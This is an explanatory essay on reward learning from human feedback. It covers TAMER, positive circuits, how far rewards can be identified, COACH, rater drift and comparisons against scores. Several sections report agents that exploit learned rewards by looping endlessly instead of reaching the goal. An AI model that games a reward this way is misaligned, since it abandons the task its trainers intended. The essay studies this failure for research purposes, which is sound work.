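People training an agent tend to give more approval than disapproval, even when it performs badly. In Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen study, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone totaled the signals from 27 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris and 19 who had trained them on Mountain Car. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts of both. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines per game, but their trainers still gave more positive reward.

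This does no harm to a myopic agent, but it can ruin one that adds rewards up. Suppose the agent can walk in a circle, and the predicted approval along the circle averages 0.5 per step. If the episode ends at the goal, the rewards end there too, whereas the circle can go on for ever. With γ = 1 its value is infinite. With γ = 0.99 it is

$$0.5 + 0.5(0.99) + 0.5(0.99)^2 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1-0.99} = 50$$

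Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. (The conference paper that first described the problem, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, gives the sum as 100, which the later article corrects.)

If the circle passes right next to the goal, the agent will leave it only when the final step is worth more than continuing to circle. Each key press adds 1 to the reward, so with γ = 0.99 the trainer would need more than 50 presses for a step that lasts 800 milliseconds. With γ = 0.9 the circle is worth 5. With γ = 0.7 it is worth about 1.7, so two presses would be enough, and a myopic agent needs only one.

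Trainers can create positive circuits even when they judge every action correctly. Suppose each step towards the goal earns +1 and each step back earns −0.5. The right action always has the higher score, so TAMER would walk straight to the goal. But an agent with γ = 1 will step back and forth forever, because each round trip earns 0.5. To prevent this, the trainer would have to ensure that no loop has a positive total, which is an unnatural way to give feedback.

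### The problem in practice

To test whether this happens with real feedback, Knox and Stone kept the reward models that the 19 Mountain Car trainers had produced with TAMER fixed, and had new agents learn from each one under 15 discount factors. The agents used a version of Sarsa that looked up to three steps ahead. Each made 4,000 attempts, and an attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

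With γ = 1, the car never reached the top in the last 500 attempts for any of the 19 models, which is the worst possible performance. With γ = 0.99, the same happened for 18 of the 19. The agents had still learned to collect approval, since for every model the agent with γ = 1 collected more predicted approval per attempt than the agent with γ = 0. Many agents with γ = 1 did well at first, then got worse as they learned more about how to collect approval. The researchers watched five of them, and all were going round in circles.

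However, these trainers had taught myopic agents, and people may give different feedback to an agent that plans ahead. A second experiment therefore used the same discount factor during training. Online workers taught a simulated robot frog to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Knox and Stone randomly assigned the workers to γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Removing unusable sessions, such as those with hardly any feedback, left 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 trainers in the five groups. A session ended when the agent had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

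The agents did worse as the discount factor increased. Significantly fewer of them reached the water all five times with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1 than with γ = 0. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant, but only a large difference would have been significant in groups this small. Within every group, each agent that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any agent that did.

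Most trainers with γ = 0.99 or 1 adapted by giving more negative than positive reward, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had any effect. But at the end of training, 35 of the 42 reward models still contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who had given mostly negative reward.

### Making the goal a gateway

Knox and Stone reject making all rewards negative as a solution because it works only if every way of ending the episode is good. Negative rewards teach the agent to end the episode as soon as possible. If a crash also ends the episode and is closer than the goal, the agent will crash.

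The researchers instead made the task continuing, so the agent returned to the start whenever it reached the goal, and the planner also counted the rewards from the next round. Reaching the goal no longer meant giving up all future approval. In a task that never ends, adding a constant *c* to every reward raises the value of every policy by the same amount, *c*/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. The trainer's overall generosity therefore doesn't affect a perfect planner's choice of policy, but the route to the goal still has to earn more reward than any loop.

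Knox and Stone repeated the grid-world experiment in this form, with 20 to 23 trainers per group. The harm from high discount factors disappeared, and the four groups with γ below 1 did not differ significantly. In the γ = 0.99 group, which had the highest success rate, 19 of 23 agents reached the water five times within 300 steps.

Planning ahead also brought the expected benefits. The researchers started each successful agent from ten cells away from the best route, some of which the agent might never have visited in training. With γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 agents found the water from all ten. The researchers then blocked the best route near its end. Nine of the 19 found another way to the water, compared with one of 14 for γ = 0.9 and none for lower discount factors. The first result could partly depend on which cells the agents had visited during training. The second is better evidence that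 agents had learned something about the goal, although more than half still failed.

### Larger tasks and bad endings

VI-TAMER can update every state 40 times per step because the task has only 30 states. In a larger task, a planner has to concentrate its updates on states near the agent. Knox and Stone tested this with aVI-TAMER, which repeatedly simulates sequences of up to 40 steps from the agent's current position and updates only the states along them.

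In the continuing grid world with γ = 0.99, the median aVI-TAMER agent needed 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. The trainers' generosity is again the likely cause. Every state starts with a value of 0, and states near the agent soon gain positive values, while distant ones stay at 0 because the planner hasn't examined them. The agent therefore stays where it is, and the trainer never gets a chance to reward it near the water. Higher starting values would encourage exploration, but an agent that keeps exploring against the trainer's feedback might confuse and exhaust them.

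With this planner, the continuing version of the grid world was no longer clearly better than the episodic one. In Mountain Car, where the learning algorithm also concentrated on nearby states, the continuing version performed better at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, although performance was still poor above 0.9.

The last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the water. Falling in ended the episode or, in the continuing version, sent the agent back to the start. VI-TAMER with a continuing task again did best. In the episodic version, more agents reached the water ten times with aVI-TAMER than with VI-TAMER, even though aVI-TAMER is the weaker planner. Knox and Stone suspect this is because aVI-TAMER was worse at finding the positive circuits. They recommend myopic learning for current applications and leave planning ahead to further research.

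### Why a ranking of equal-length clips leaves zero undefined

A reward of 0 has two meanings in these experiments. For the trainer, it is the point between approval and disapproval. In the agent's sum, it is also the reward for all the time after the episode ends, so any step with a positive reward is better than being finished. But a trainer can approve of a step towards the goal and still want the agent to reach it rather than keep walking.

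Ratings on a scale have the same problem, because their zero point depends on how they are coded. Coding a five-point scale as 1 to 5 for a regression loss gives even the worst clips positive returns, so a loop of terrible behaviour can become a positive circuit. Coding the same answers as −5 to −1 makes every clip's return negative, and the agent will then look for the quickest way to end the episode, even if that means falling into a pit.

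A ranking loss does not depend on this coding, and it would also ignore a general tendency to approve. But it doesn't supply the correct zero. Take two clips of *n* steps each and add a constant *c* to the reward for every step:

$$(\hat G_i + nc) - (\hat G_j + nc) = \hat G_i - \hat G_j$$

The constant cancels out, so the order and the ranking losses stay the same. Ranking single live signals wouldn't help, because each one covers a clip of length 1.

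*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. If each step before the goal has a reward of −1, the best policy takes the shortest route. If 2 is added to every reward, each step earns +1 and the best policy avoids the goal forever. Comparisons between equal-length clips cannot distinguish these two reward functions, however many are collected.

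Something else then has to set the zero point, whether or not the designer thinks about it. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero, which makes any loop with above-average rewards a positive circuit. This did no harm in their experiments because they made all episodes the same length, so finishing a task did not change how long the agent collected rewards.

Comparisons between clips of different lengths carry information about where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose a person prefers a clip that reaches the goal in three steps to one that takes five. A reward of −1 per step gives returns of −3 and −5, which matches that preference, while +1 per step gives 3 and 5, which reverses it. If we add *c* to the −1 at every step, the order is right only if −3 + 3*c* > −5 + 5*c*, which means *c* < 1. The reward per step must therefore stay below zero, so this one comparison is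 enough to rule out endless circling in the example. This assumes that people judge clips by total reward and regard the time after arrival as worth 0.

### What unlimited data would determine

When several reward functions fit even unlimited data, the reward is only partially identifiable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions each kind of data leaves possible. This uncertainty is harmless if all the remaining reward functions have the same best policies.

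One harmless change is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(*s*) to every state and changes the rewards as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains a credit when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves, so the credits cancel along the way. The total changes only by −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does next.

Adding a constant to every reward can be a form of potential shaping. With γ = 0.99 and Φ = −100 in every state, each reward rises by exactly 1. But Φ must be 0 in states that end the episode, so the equivalence holds only in tasks that never end. The trainers' generosity therefore stopped affecting the best policy once Knox and Stone made the grid world a continuing task.

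The table summarises the main results, leaving aside rewards for steps that can never happen. "Noisy" means that people make mistakes exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains unknown | Enough to find a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of complete episodes | Shaping with Φ = 0 in all starting states | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Shaping with the same Φ in all starting states | Yes |
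| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing | Yes |
| Error-free order of clips of any length | The scale, and in some environments more about the sizes of rewards | Not always |
| Error-free choices between gambles over complete episodes | The scale, and shaping with the same Φ in all starting states | Yes |

The third row doesn't contradict the argument about equal-length clips, because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between clips of any length. These include comparing a single step with an empty clip, whose return is 0, which directly shows whether the step's reward is above or below zero. Their results don't cover data with limits on clip length, which they leave to future work.

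The fourth row shows that an error-free order can also determine the zero point if the clips vary enough in length. It may not determine the sizes of the rewards, as in the earlier choice between a safe policy and a gamble. Noisy comparisons reveal those sizes only if people's mistakes follow the assumed formula, and real data sets are always limited.

### Preferences with and without endings

The missing zero had a large effect in an experiment with real people. Knox and colleagues asked online workers to compare short clips from a delivery game, in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a destination without running into sheep. They scored the learned policies on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and the best policy gets 1. When they removed the clips in which the episode ended early, the usual method, which assumes that people compare total rewards, scored −12.7. When they included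 those clips and fixed the reward after the end at 0, it learned near-optimal behaviour even from a tenth of the data. A follow-up, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), also found near-optimal behaviour more often after adding pairs of clips that help determine the constant.

Setting the reward to 0 after the episode ends is still an assumption about what people value. Someone may want a robot to finish early so that it can do something else useful.

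Knox and colleagues instead assume that people compare the quality of decisions. Their model measures a clip's regret, the expected return the agent lost by not making the best choices. A constant that changes the best policy also changes which clips contain good decisions, so equal-length comparisons can detect it. This method scored 0.999 without the early endings, but the training program has to keep estimating the best policy as the reward model changes, which is difficult in complex tasks.

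*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people do judge decisions in this way, the usual method approximates the advantage of each action instead of a reward. The advantage is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for all others, so no loop could have a positive total if the values were exact. Small errors in the estimated values can make a loop's total positive.

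The researchers tested this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, using preferences generated by a program. They compared an agent that added up the learned scores with one that always took the highest-scoring action, as TAMER does. The agents performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could tell which agent did better from whether the best loop had a positive total and whether the right policy was supposed to finish. Loops with positive totals can therefore arise without a generous trainer, because the preference data don't determine where zero lies on the score scale.

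Chatbot training usually avoids the problem. Knox and colleagues point out that developers treat each answer as a separate task with a discount factor of 0, even within a longer conversation. Adding a constant to every score then doesn't change which answer is best.

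## COACH: ratings that depend on how well the agent is already doing

TAMER and VI-TAMER assume that the trainer has a fixed opinion of each action in each state, which the agent can learn by regression. But MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that a trainer's signal also depends on the agent's current policy, and that people praise a mediocre action from a bad agent but punish the same action from a good one. If so, no fixed function of state and action can fit the signals, and a regression would settle near the average of the praise and the punishment.

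### The dog-training study

To test this, MacGlashan and colleagues had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell in a grid as fast as possible without crossing green cells. After every step, the worker moved a slider whose labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers coded the answers from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at 0.

The slider had no effect on the dog, because the researchers had programmed its behaviour for all three runs. The first two runs differed between groups, but in the third every worker saw the same "alright" behaviour, a detour that avoided the green cells. The table gives the feedback on the first step of the third run, when everyone was judging the same action in the same state.

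| Group | Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Straight through the green cells | 9.8 | 24 |
| Steady | The same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Degrading | The shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

The improving group differed significantly from each of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other. This is stronger evidence than the earlier observation that people give less feedback as an agent improves, which could be due to tiredness. However, it concerns a single step, and the paper doesn't give the number of workers. The researchers had also told the workers beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", which may have made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary training.

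### The advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback is close to the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy π afterwards. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent also uses π to choose the first action, so it is the average of the *Q* values in that state, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action.

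Suppose three actions in one state have *Q* values of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent already behaves perfectly everywhere else. The advantages then depend on what the agent usually does in this state:

| The agent's usual choice | *V* | Advantage of action 1 | Advantage of action 2 | Advantage of action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Each action equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
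| Action 3 | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

Action 2 earns praise at first and punishment later, although its consequences never change. An earlier version of the paper by MacGlashan and colleagues uses a similar example to connect the advantage with how animal trainers deliberately give feedback. Trainers reward a rough approximation of the behaviour, then stop rewarding it once the animal can do better. They also reward large improvements more than small ones and gradually phase out rewards for what the animal has already learned.

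The dog study only partly fits this. If feedback equalled the advantage, the steady group would have given neutral feedback, since a dog's usual behaviour has an advantage of 0, and the degrading group would have been the harshest. But the steady group's average was the lowest of the three, perhaps because those workers were impatient with a dog that wasn't learning. The study therefore supports the claim that feedback depends on the policy better than the claim that it equals the advantage.

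### COACH's update

COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", belongs to a family of algorithms with two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer. If *f* is the feedback and θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

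The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, negative feedback moves it the opposite way, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for the agent trying some actions less often than others. If an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability and has one adjustable score for each, feedback of +1 with a step size of 0.05 raises the probability of the chosen action from 50% to about 51.2%.

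COACH has no reward model to predict the feedback, so the agent can't continue training after the trainer leaves. The proof that COACH reaches a local optimum (a policy that no small change would improve) allows the feedback to be the advantage, or *Q* minus any other number that is the same for all the actions in a state. A trainer who becomes stricter and takes 2 points off every signal therefore doesn't change the average update, because the action probabilities must add up to 1 and can't all fall together. But the trainer has to respond to every action, because a step without feedback counts as 0 however strict the trainer is.

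For live training, COACH assigns each signal to the action from about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. The trainer can choose how fast the weight decreases. On the robot described below, which acted every 33 milliseconds, a signal of +1 or −1 mostly affected actions from the preceding second. A signal of +4 kept 83% of its weight for actions a minute earlier, so the trainer could use it to reward a long sequence.

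### Simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that, like Sarsa, adds up expected future rewards. The agent had to cross a grid of 40 cells while avoiding a row of forbidden ones. A program supplied three kinds of feedback, and they ran each algorithm 99 times with each kind.

| Feedback | COACH | TAMER | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
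| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 in forbidden cells | Poor, but reasonable when feedback also reached earlier actions | Could fail to learn | Learned well |
| The same, with +1 for each correct action | Good | Slightly better than COACH | Failed because of positive circuits |
| The advantage | Best | 29% of runs never improved | 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should control the type of feedback carefully, or build agents that can infer the type. The experiment can't show which type people give. No real trainer could compute the exact advantage, because that requires knowing the agent's policy.

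The comparison is also not quite fair to TAMER, because the experiment uses a simplified version that adds each signal to its prediction, whereas the original moves the prediction towards the signal. When an action earns +5 and later −5, the simplified version keeps the sum, while the original gradually replaces the old rating with the new one.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues later got a different result for Q-learning in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021). It did well with all three types of feedback they tested, including the advantage, while TAMER again had difficulty with the advantage. They also found that COACH ignores the discount factor, so if the feedback is an ordinary reward, the agent can learn to choose a large distant reward over a smaller immediate one even when the smaller one is worth more after discounting. Their variant,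 E-COACH, gives later steps in an episode less weight, and they prove that it converges with all three types of feedback.

### A robot that unlearned what the trainer praised

One of the researchers then used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to perform five behaviours with a pink ball and a cylinder. Training each one took less than two minutes. In one, the robot learned to follow the ball, and the trainer then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several steps. The experiment shows that COACH can train a real robot, but the only trainer knew how both algorithms worked, so it provides little evidence of how often other people would succeed.

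The most informative result was a failure the researchers could reproduce with TAMER. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball, and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They taught it to stay by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, then taught it to move forward. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded this once, it moved forward.

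This happens because the model is trained by regression. Suppose it predicts 3 for staying and 2 for moving forward. If the trainer presses once for staying, the signal is 1, so the model lowers its prediction for staying. After a large enough update, moving forward has the higher score. The trainer meant to approve of staying, but the algorithm treated the signal as an exact quantity that was smaller than predicted. With COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

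A ranking loss on the same signals might not have helped. If the presses for moving forward had added up to 2, staying would still have ranked lower with its single press.

### How consistent are people's scores?

Ratings can change even when the agent's behaviour doesn't. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) had 90 online workers rate 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The second 100 clips were identical to the first 100, but the researchers didn't tell the workers this, and three robotics experts in a pilot study hadn't noticed it.

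| Type of rating | Clips with the same rating both times |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| 0–10, exact match | 25.2% |
| 0–10, within 1 point | 58.2% |
| 0–10, within 2 points | 77.7% |

Scores on the longer scale were thus about as consistent as binary ratings if scores within 2 points of each other count as matching. Agreement by chance is less likely under this criterion, since two random scores spread evenly over the scale would match 40% of the time, while two random binary ratings would match 50% of the time. Scoring took about 30 minutes in both groups. However, a loss that treats 6 and 8 as different quantities will mostly fit noise in that difference.

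Part of the inconsistency came from workers shifting their whole scale. For 74 of the 90 workers, the average rating changed by more than 0.5 points out of 10, or by more than 5 percentage points for binary ratings. Of these, 48 became more generous and 26 stricter, so rising standards can't be the whole explanation, at least when people watch the same behaviour twice. On the 0–10 scale, the typical worker's scores also had a significantly different distribution from those of 84% of the other workers, compared with 58% for binary ratings.

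Yu and colleagues' correction, STEADY, estimates what each person means by a high or low score. It splits the first 20 scores at their average into a positive and a negative group, then adds each later score to whichever group keeps the two groups furthest apart. Each score becomes a positive or negative signal whose strength depends on where the score falls within its group. The researchers trained one TAMER agent on each worker's feedback and tested it on the robot, where the total reward could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY scored 4.2 points higher on average than those trained on binary ratings and 5.1 points higher than those trained on the raw scores minus 5.

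The raw scores therefore contained useful information that regression did not extract. But STEADY mainly adapts to a person's habits, because its groups accumulate scores over the whole session. A simpler method that tracked recent changes, by comparing each score with the average of a moving window of 20, did 6.1 points worse than STEADY. The study covers a single easy task over half an hour, so it can't show what happens to people's scores over days or weeks.

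### Two clips, one early and one late

A ranking loss is unaffected by how generous a person's ratings are overall, but it can still be misled if their standard changes. Suppose a person is training a simulated robot to walk. Early on, when the robot mostly falls over, the person gives 7 out of 10 to clip A, in which it takes one step. An hour later, they give 5 to clip B, in which it takes two steps. They would choose B if they compared the clips side by side, even though they gave A the higher rating.

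To put numbers on this, let each rating *c* be the clip's quality *q* minus the person's standard *b* at the time. If the qualities are 8 and 9 and the standard rises from 1 to 4, the ratings are 7 and 5. In general,

$$c_B - c_A = (q_B - q_A) - (b_{\text{late}} - b_{\text{early}})$$

In a side-by-side comparison, the rater judges both clips by the same standard, so the last bracket is zero. Ranking the clips by their ratings gives the right order only if the difference in quality is greater than the drift. Here B is better by 1 but the drift is 3, so the ratings put A first. On this pair, a reward model that correctly scores B one point above A has a Bradley–Terry loss of 1.31, while one that scores A one point above B has a loss of 0.31, so training would favour the wrong model.

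Using only the order of the ratings still avoids some errors. A late clip C with a quality of 12 would get a rating of 8, so it would correctly rank above A. Regression would learn a gap of 1 instead of 4, but a ranking loss uses only which clip is rated higher. The order is most likely to be wrong for pairs that are close in quality but far apart in time, and a training session produces many of these because the agent improves gradually. The order of the advantages in the earlier table can be reversed in the same way. Action 3 ranks above action 2 within each row, but the +5 for action 2 at the start is higher than the 0 for action 3 at the end.

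*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) limits the problem by turning live ratings into preferences only when the ratings were given close together in time. It takes ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and forms all 45 pairs. Two ratings count as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the scale. The data came from 50 people who had rated agents in three games for an earlier system, which used regression.

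For the 15 people with the best scores on cognitive tests, the preferences trained better agents than regression in all three games. When Ji and Chen formed pairs across the whole session instead, performance dropped, as one would expect if the drift in the ratings had carried over into the order. With all 50 people, the method did slightly worse than regression in one game until they combined the 50 reward models by voting. Their direct evidence of drift is also limited. They show that similar clips received different ratings at different times, but random inconsistency could also produce this. Because the windows are so short, no pair directly compares early behaviour with late behaviour.

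### Votes on chatbots that did not change

A much larger data set, from the website Chatbot Arena, contains absolute and relative judgements of the same pairs of answers. People compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions stayed fixed.

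For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. It also rose among votes from the same network address on the same pair, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain the whole increase. People's choices between the answers held steady. Between January and August 2024, "both are bad" verdicts grew by roughly 14 points as a share of all votes. Among the votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share moved by at most 1.9 points in either direction.

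This is good evidence that side-by-side choices resist drift, although the stronger model's share fell during 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of models. People may also have started asking harder questions, but adjusting for the prompts' language, content and difficulty only reduced the monthly rise to 1.63 points.

The drift was large enough to hide progress. Judging by the votes between models, a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, but across the whole site the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% to 20.6%. Someone who trained a reward model on those verdicts alone, without correcting for the date, would find almost no sign of improvement.

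The cause seems to differ from the one in the dog study, where two runs of bad behaviour were enough to make people more generous. In Chatbot Arena, a strong model in the previous comparison did not make the next vote harsher. Arena voters seem to have adjusted slowly to better chatbots in general, rather than following one learner's progress as the dog's trainers did.

### Measuring drift with unchanged examples

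Comparisons avoid drift but don't show whether both items are bad. Another option is to keep the ratings and measure the drift with items that never change. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not include a given model, then subtracted it from the votes on pairs that did. Across 18 models, this reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a similar design in which scientists rated new AI-generated research ideas in two waves and the same human-written idea both times.

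*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) recommends having two people rate some of the same items to separate differences between reviewers from changes in the agent. But it points out that if both reviewers' standards drift together, the result looks exactly like a change in the agent.

A rating interface can also supply the reference directly. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), people scoring a robot's behaviour saw four clips they had scored earlier, along with those scores, which they could revise. Each rating is then partly a comparison but is still given on a scale. A few users trained a good policy with about 300 scores, though the trial doesn't show how much the reference clips contributed.

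The simplest way to measure drift in ratings of a learning agent would be to show raters a few old clips again at intervals and see how their ratings change. Yu and colleagues' results suggest doing this separately for each person. Some raters become more generous and others stricter, so an average correction could be close to zero and leave most of each person's drift uncorrected.

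## Early tests of order against score: simulated control, Atari and robot videos

Drift is a fault in the ratings, but a reward model can also have trouble learning from error-free scores. Christiano and colleagues found this in 2017 when they replaced comparisons with exact scores from the tasks' own reward functions.

### Error-free scores in simulated control and Atari

Christiano and colleagues tested their comparison method on eight simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk, and on seven Atari games. Each comes with a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure how well it had learned. They also used it to build an artificial judge, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 human comparisons, agents did nearly as well on the robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. On Atari, agents trained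 with 5,500 human comparisons improved a good deal in most games but matched ordinary reinforcement learning in only some.

The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time to see how much each part mattered. In one test, the artificial judge reported the true total reward of a clip instead of choosing between two clips, and the reward model learned to predict the totals with a squared-error loss. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than scores. On the Atari games, the two methods performed quite differently, but neither was consistently better.

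For the robots, training on scores produced worse agents than training on comparisons. This is surprising at first, since the scores contained more information and anyone who has the exact totals can work out every comparison. Christiano and colleagues think this happened because the scale of the rewards varies a lot in these tasks, which makes regression harder.

Suppose a robot that can hardly stand earns totals of 1 and 2 in two clips, and a robot that runs well earns 100 and 120. If a reward model's predictions are all 10% too low, its squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 100 and 144. Training will concentrate on the last two clips and may leave the first two in the wrong order, although a robot that can hardly stand needs that distinction to improve. With the Bradley–Terry loss, a model that predicts the correct totals has a loss of 0.31 on the first pair and practically zero on the second,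 so training concentrates instead on the clips that are hardest to tell apart.

In the Atari games, the researchers limited every reward to between −1 and 1, as is usual. Hitting a target then counts as 1 whether the game awards 10 points for it or 200, so the reward model has to predict little more than whether something good or bad happened. This removes the problem of scale, and comparisons no longer had an advantage. That fits the researchers' explanation, though Atari games differ from robot control in many other ways. A more direct test would be to rescale the robots' totals and run the regression again. Christiano and colleagues reject limiting rewards this way for the robot tasks, because the relative sizes of the rewards matter there.

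The test may also have been uneven. Each version had 700 labels on the robot tasks and 5,500 in Atari, but a comparison covers two clips and a score covers one. Unless the researchers corrected for this, which the paper doesn't mention, the model that learned from comparisons was trained on twice as many clips.

Because the scores were exact, the experiment provides no evidence about scores from people. The researchers asked for comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons of clips much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks, but they give no figures for this. They measured the effect of human error only for comparisons. On the robot tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the artificial judge's to equally efficient. In one task, though, people did better than the judge, apparently because they had been told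 to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

### Drawing a curve over a video

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, had a different problem with scale, because their scores came from people. They worked at DeepMind with a real robot arm that lifted and stacked objects in a basket. In their method, reward sketching, an annotator moves back and forth through a video of the robot and draws a curve underneath it. The curve's height, from 0 to 1, shows how close the robot is to finishing the task, and a green band at the top marks frames in which it has succeeded. One annotator can label hundreds of frames a minute.

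A curve like this rates every frame. The researchers trained the reward model mostly on the order of the frames within each video, rather than training it to predict the curve's height, because they found that annotators agreed well about which moments in a video were better than others but often differed in the overall scale of their curves.

Let *s* be the height that the annotator drew and $\hat r$ the model's prediction. For two frames *a* and *b* from the same video, the ranking loss applies only if the annotator drew *b* more than 0.2 higher than *a*:

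$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\left(0,\ \hat r(a) - \hat r(b) + 0.1\right)$$

If the model predicts 0.50 for *a* and 0.45 for *b*, the loss is 0.15. If it instead predicts 0.62 for *b*, the loss is zero, because *b* leads by more than the required 0.1. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss stops pushing the predictions apart once the lead is large enough.

A further loss concerns success, which the researchers define as a drawn height above 0.85:

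$$L_{\text{success}} = \begin{cases}\max\left(0,\ 0.9 - \hat r(x)\right) & \text{if } s(x) > 0.85\\[4pt] \max\left(0,\ \hat r(x) - 0.7\right) & \text{if } s(x) < 0.85\end{cases}$$

The model has to predict at least 0.9 for successful frames and at most 0.7 for all others. The total loss is $L_{\text{rank}} + 10\,L_{\text{success}}$.

Three imaginary annotators who watch the same video show what this does with differences of scale:

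| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Annotator B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Annotator C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A and B drew different curves, but the loss is the same for both. Predictions of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.92 would give a loss of zero for either curve, though no predictions could match both exactly. C put the frames in the same order, but C's curve ended just below the success threshold. For C, the prediction of 0.92 for the last frame is 0.22 too high, and multiplying by the weight of 10 gives a loss of 2.2.

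So the method is only partly ordinal. The heights now matter only for whether two frames differ by more than 0.2 and whether a frame is above 0.85. But the success threshold is an absolute judgement, in effect a rating of "done" or "not done", and it carries ten times the weight of the ranking. The green band presumably helps make this judgement consistent, since annotators are told to draw into it when the robot has succeeded. It is also easier to agree on whether a block is off the ground than on whether a grasp is 40% or 50% complete.

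The success loss allows comparison of frames from different videos, which the ranking loss does not. Ranking only within videos cancels out differences between annotators and drift from one video to the next, much as Pref-GUIDE does by pairing only ratings from the same few seconds. But if the robot never touches the block in one video and lifts it in the next, the success threshold is needed to determine which video ends better, because the order within each video does not.

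The combination also avoids the problem that VI-TAMER's agents had. All predicted rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent could in principle prefer to delay finishing the task, but success doesn't end an episode, which lasts 200 steps unless the robot has to stop for safety. If the predictions are right, the agent receives at most 0.7 per step before finishing and at least 0.9 per step afterwards.

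### What the sketches achieved

The researchers had recorded about 190 hours of robot video for each of two sets of objects, one rigid and one soft. Annotators sketched curves for between 1.6% and 3.2% of the episodes, depending on the task. The reward model then scored all of the remaining frames, and the agent learned from the recordings alone, without practising on the robot. For rigid objects, Cabi and colleagues tested each agent from ten starting positions in each of three conditions:

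| Task | Episodes with sketches | Success with familiar objects | Success in harder set-ups | Success with new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the green object | 894 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Stack green on red | 1,201 | 60% | 40% | 40% |

For a third task, lifting a cloth, they used 585 sketched episodes and tested the agent 50 times from random starting positions. It succeeded 74% of the time.

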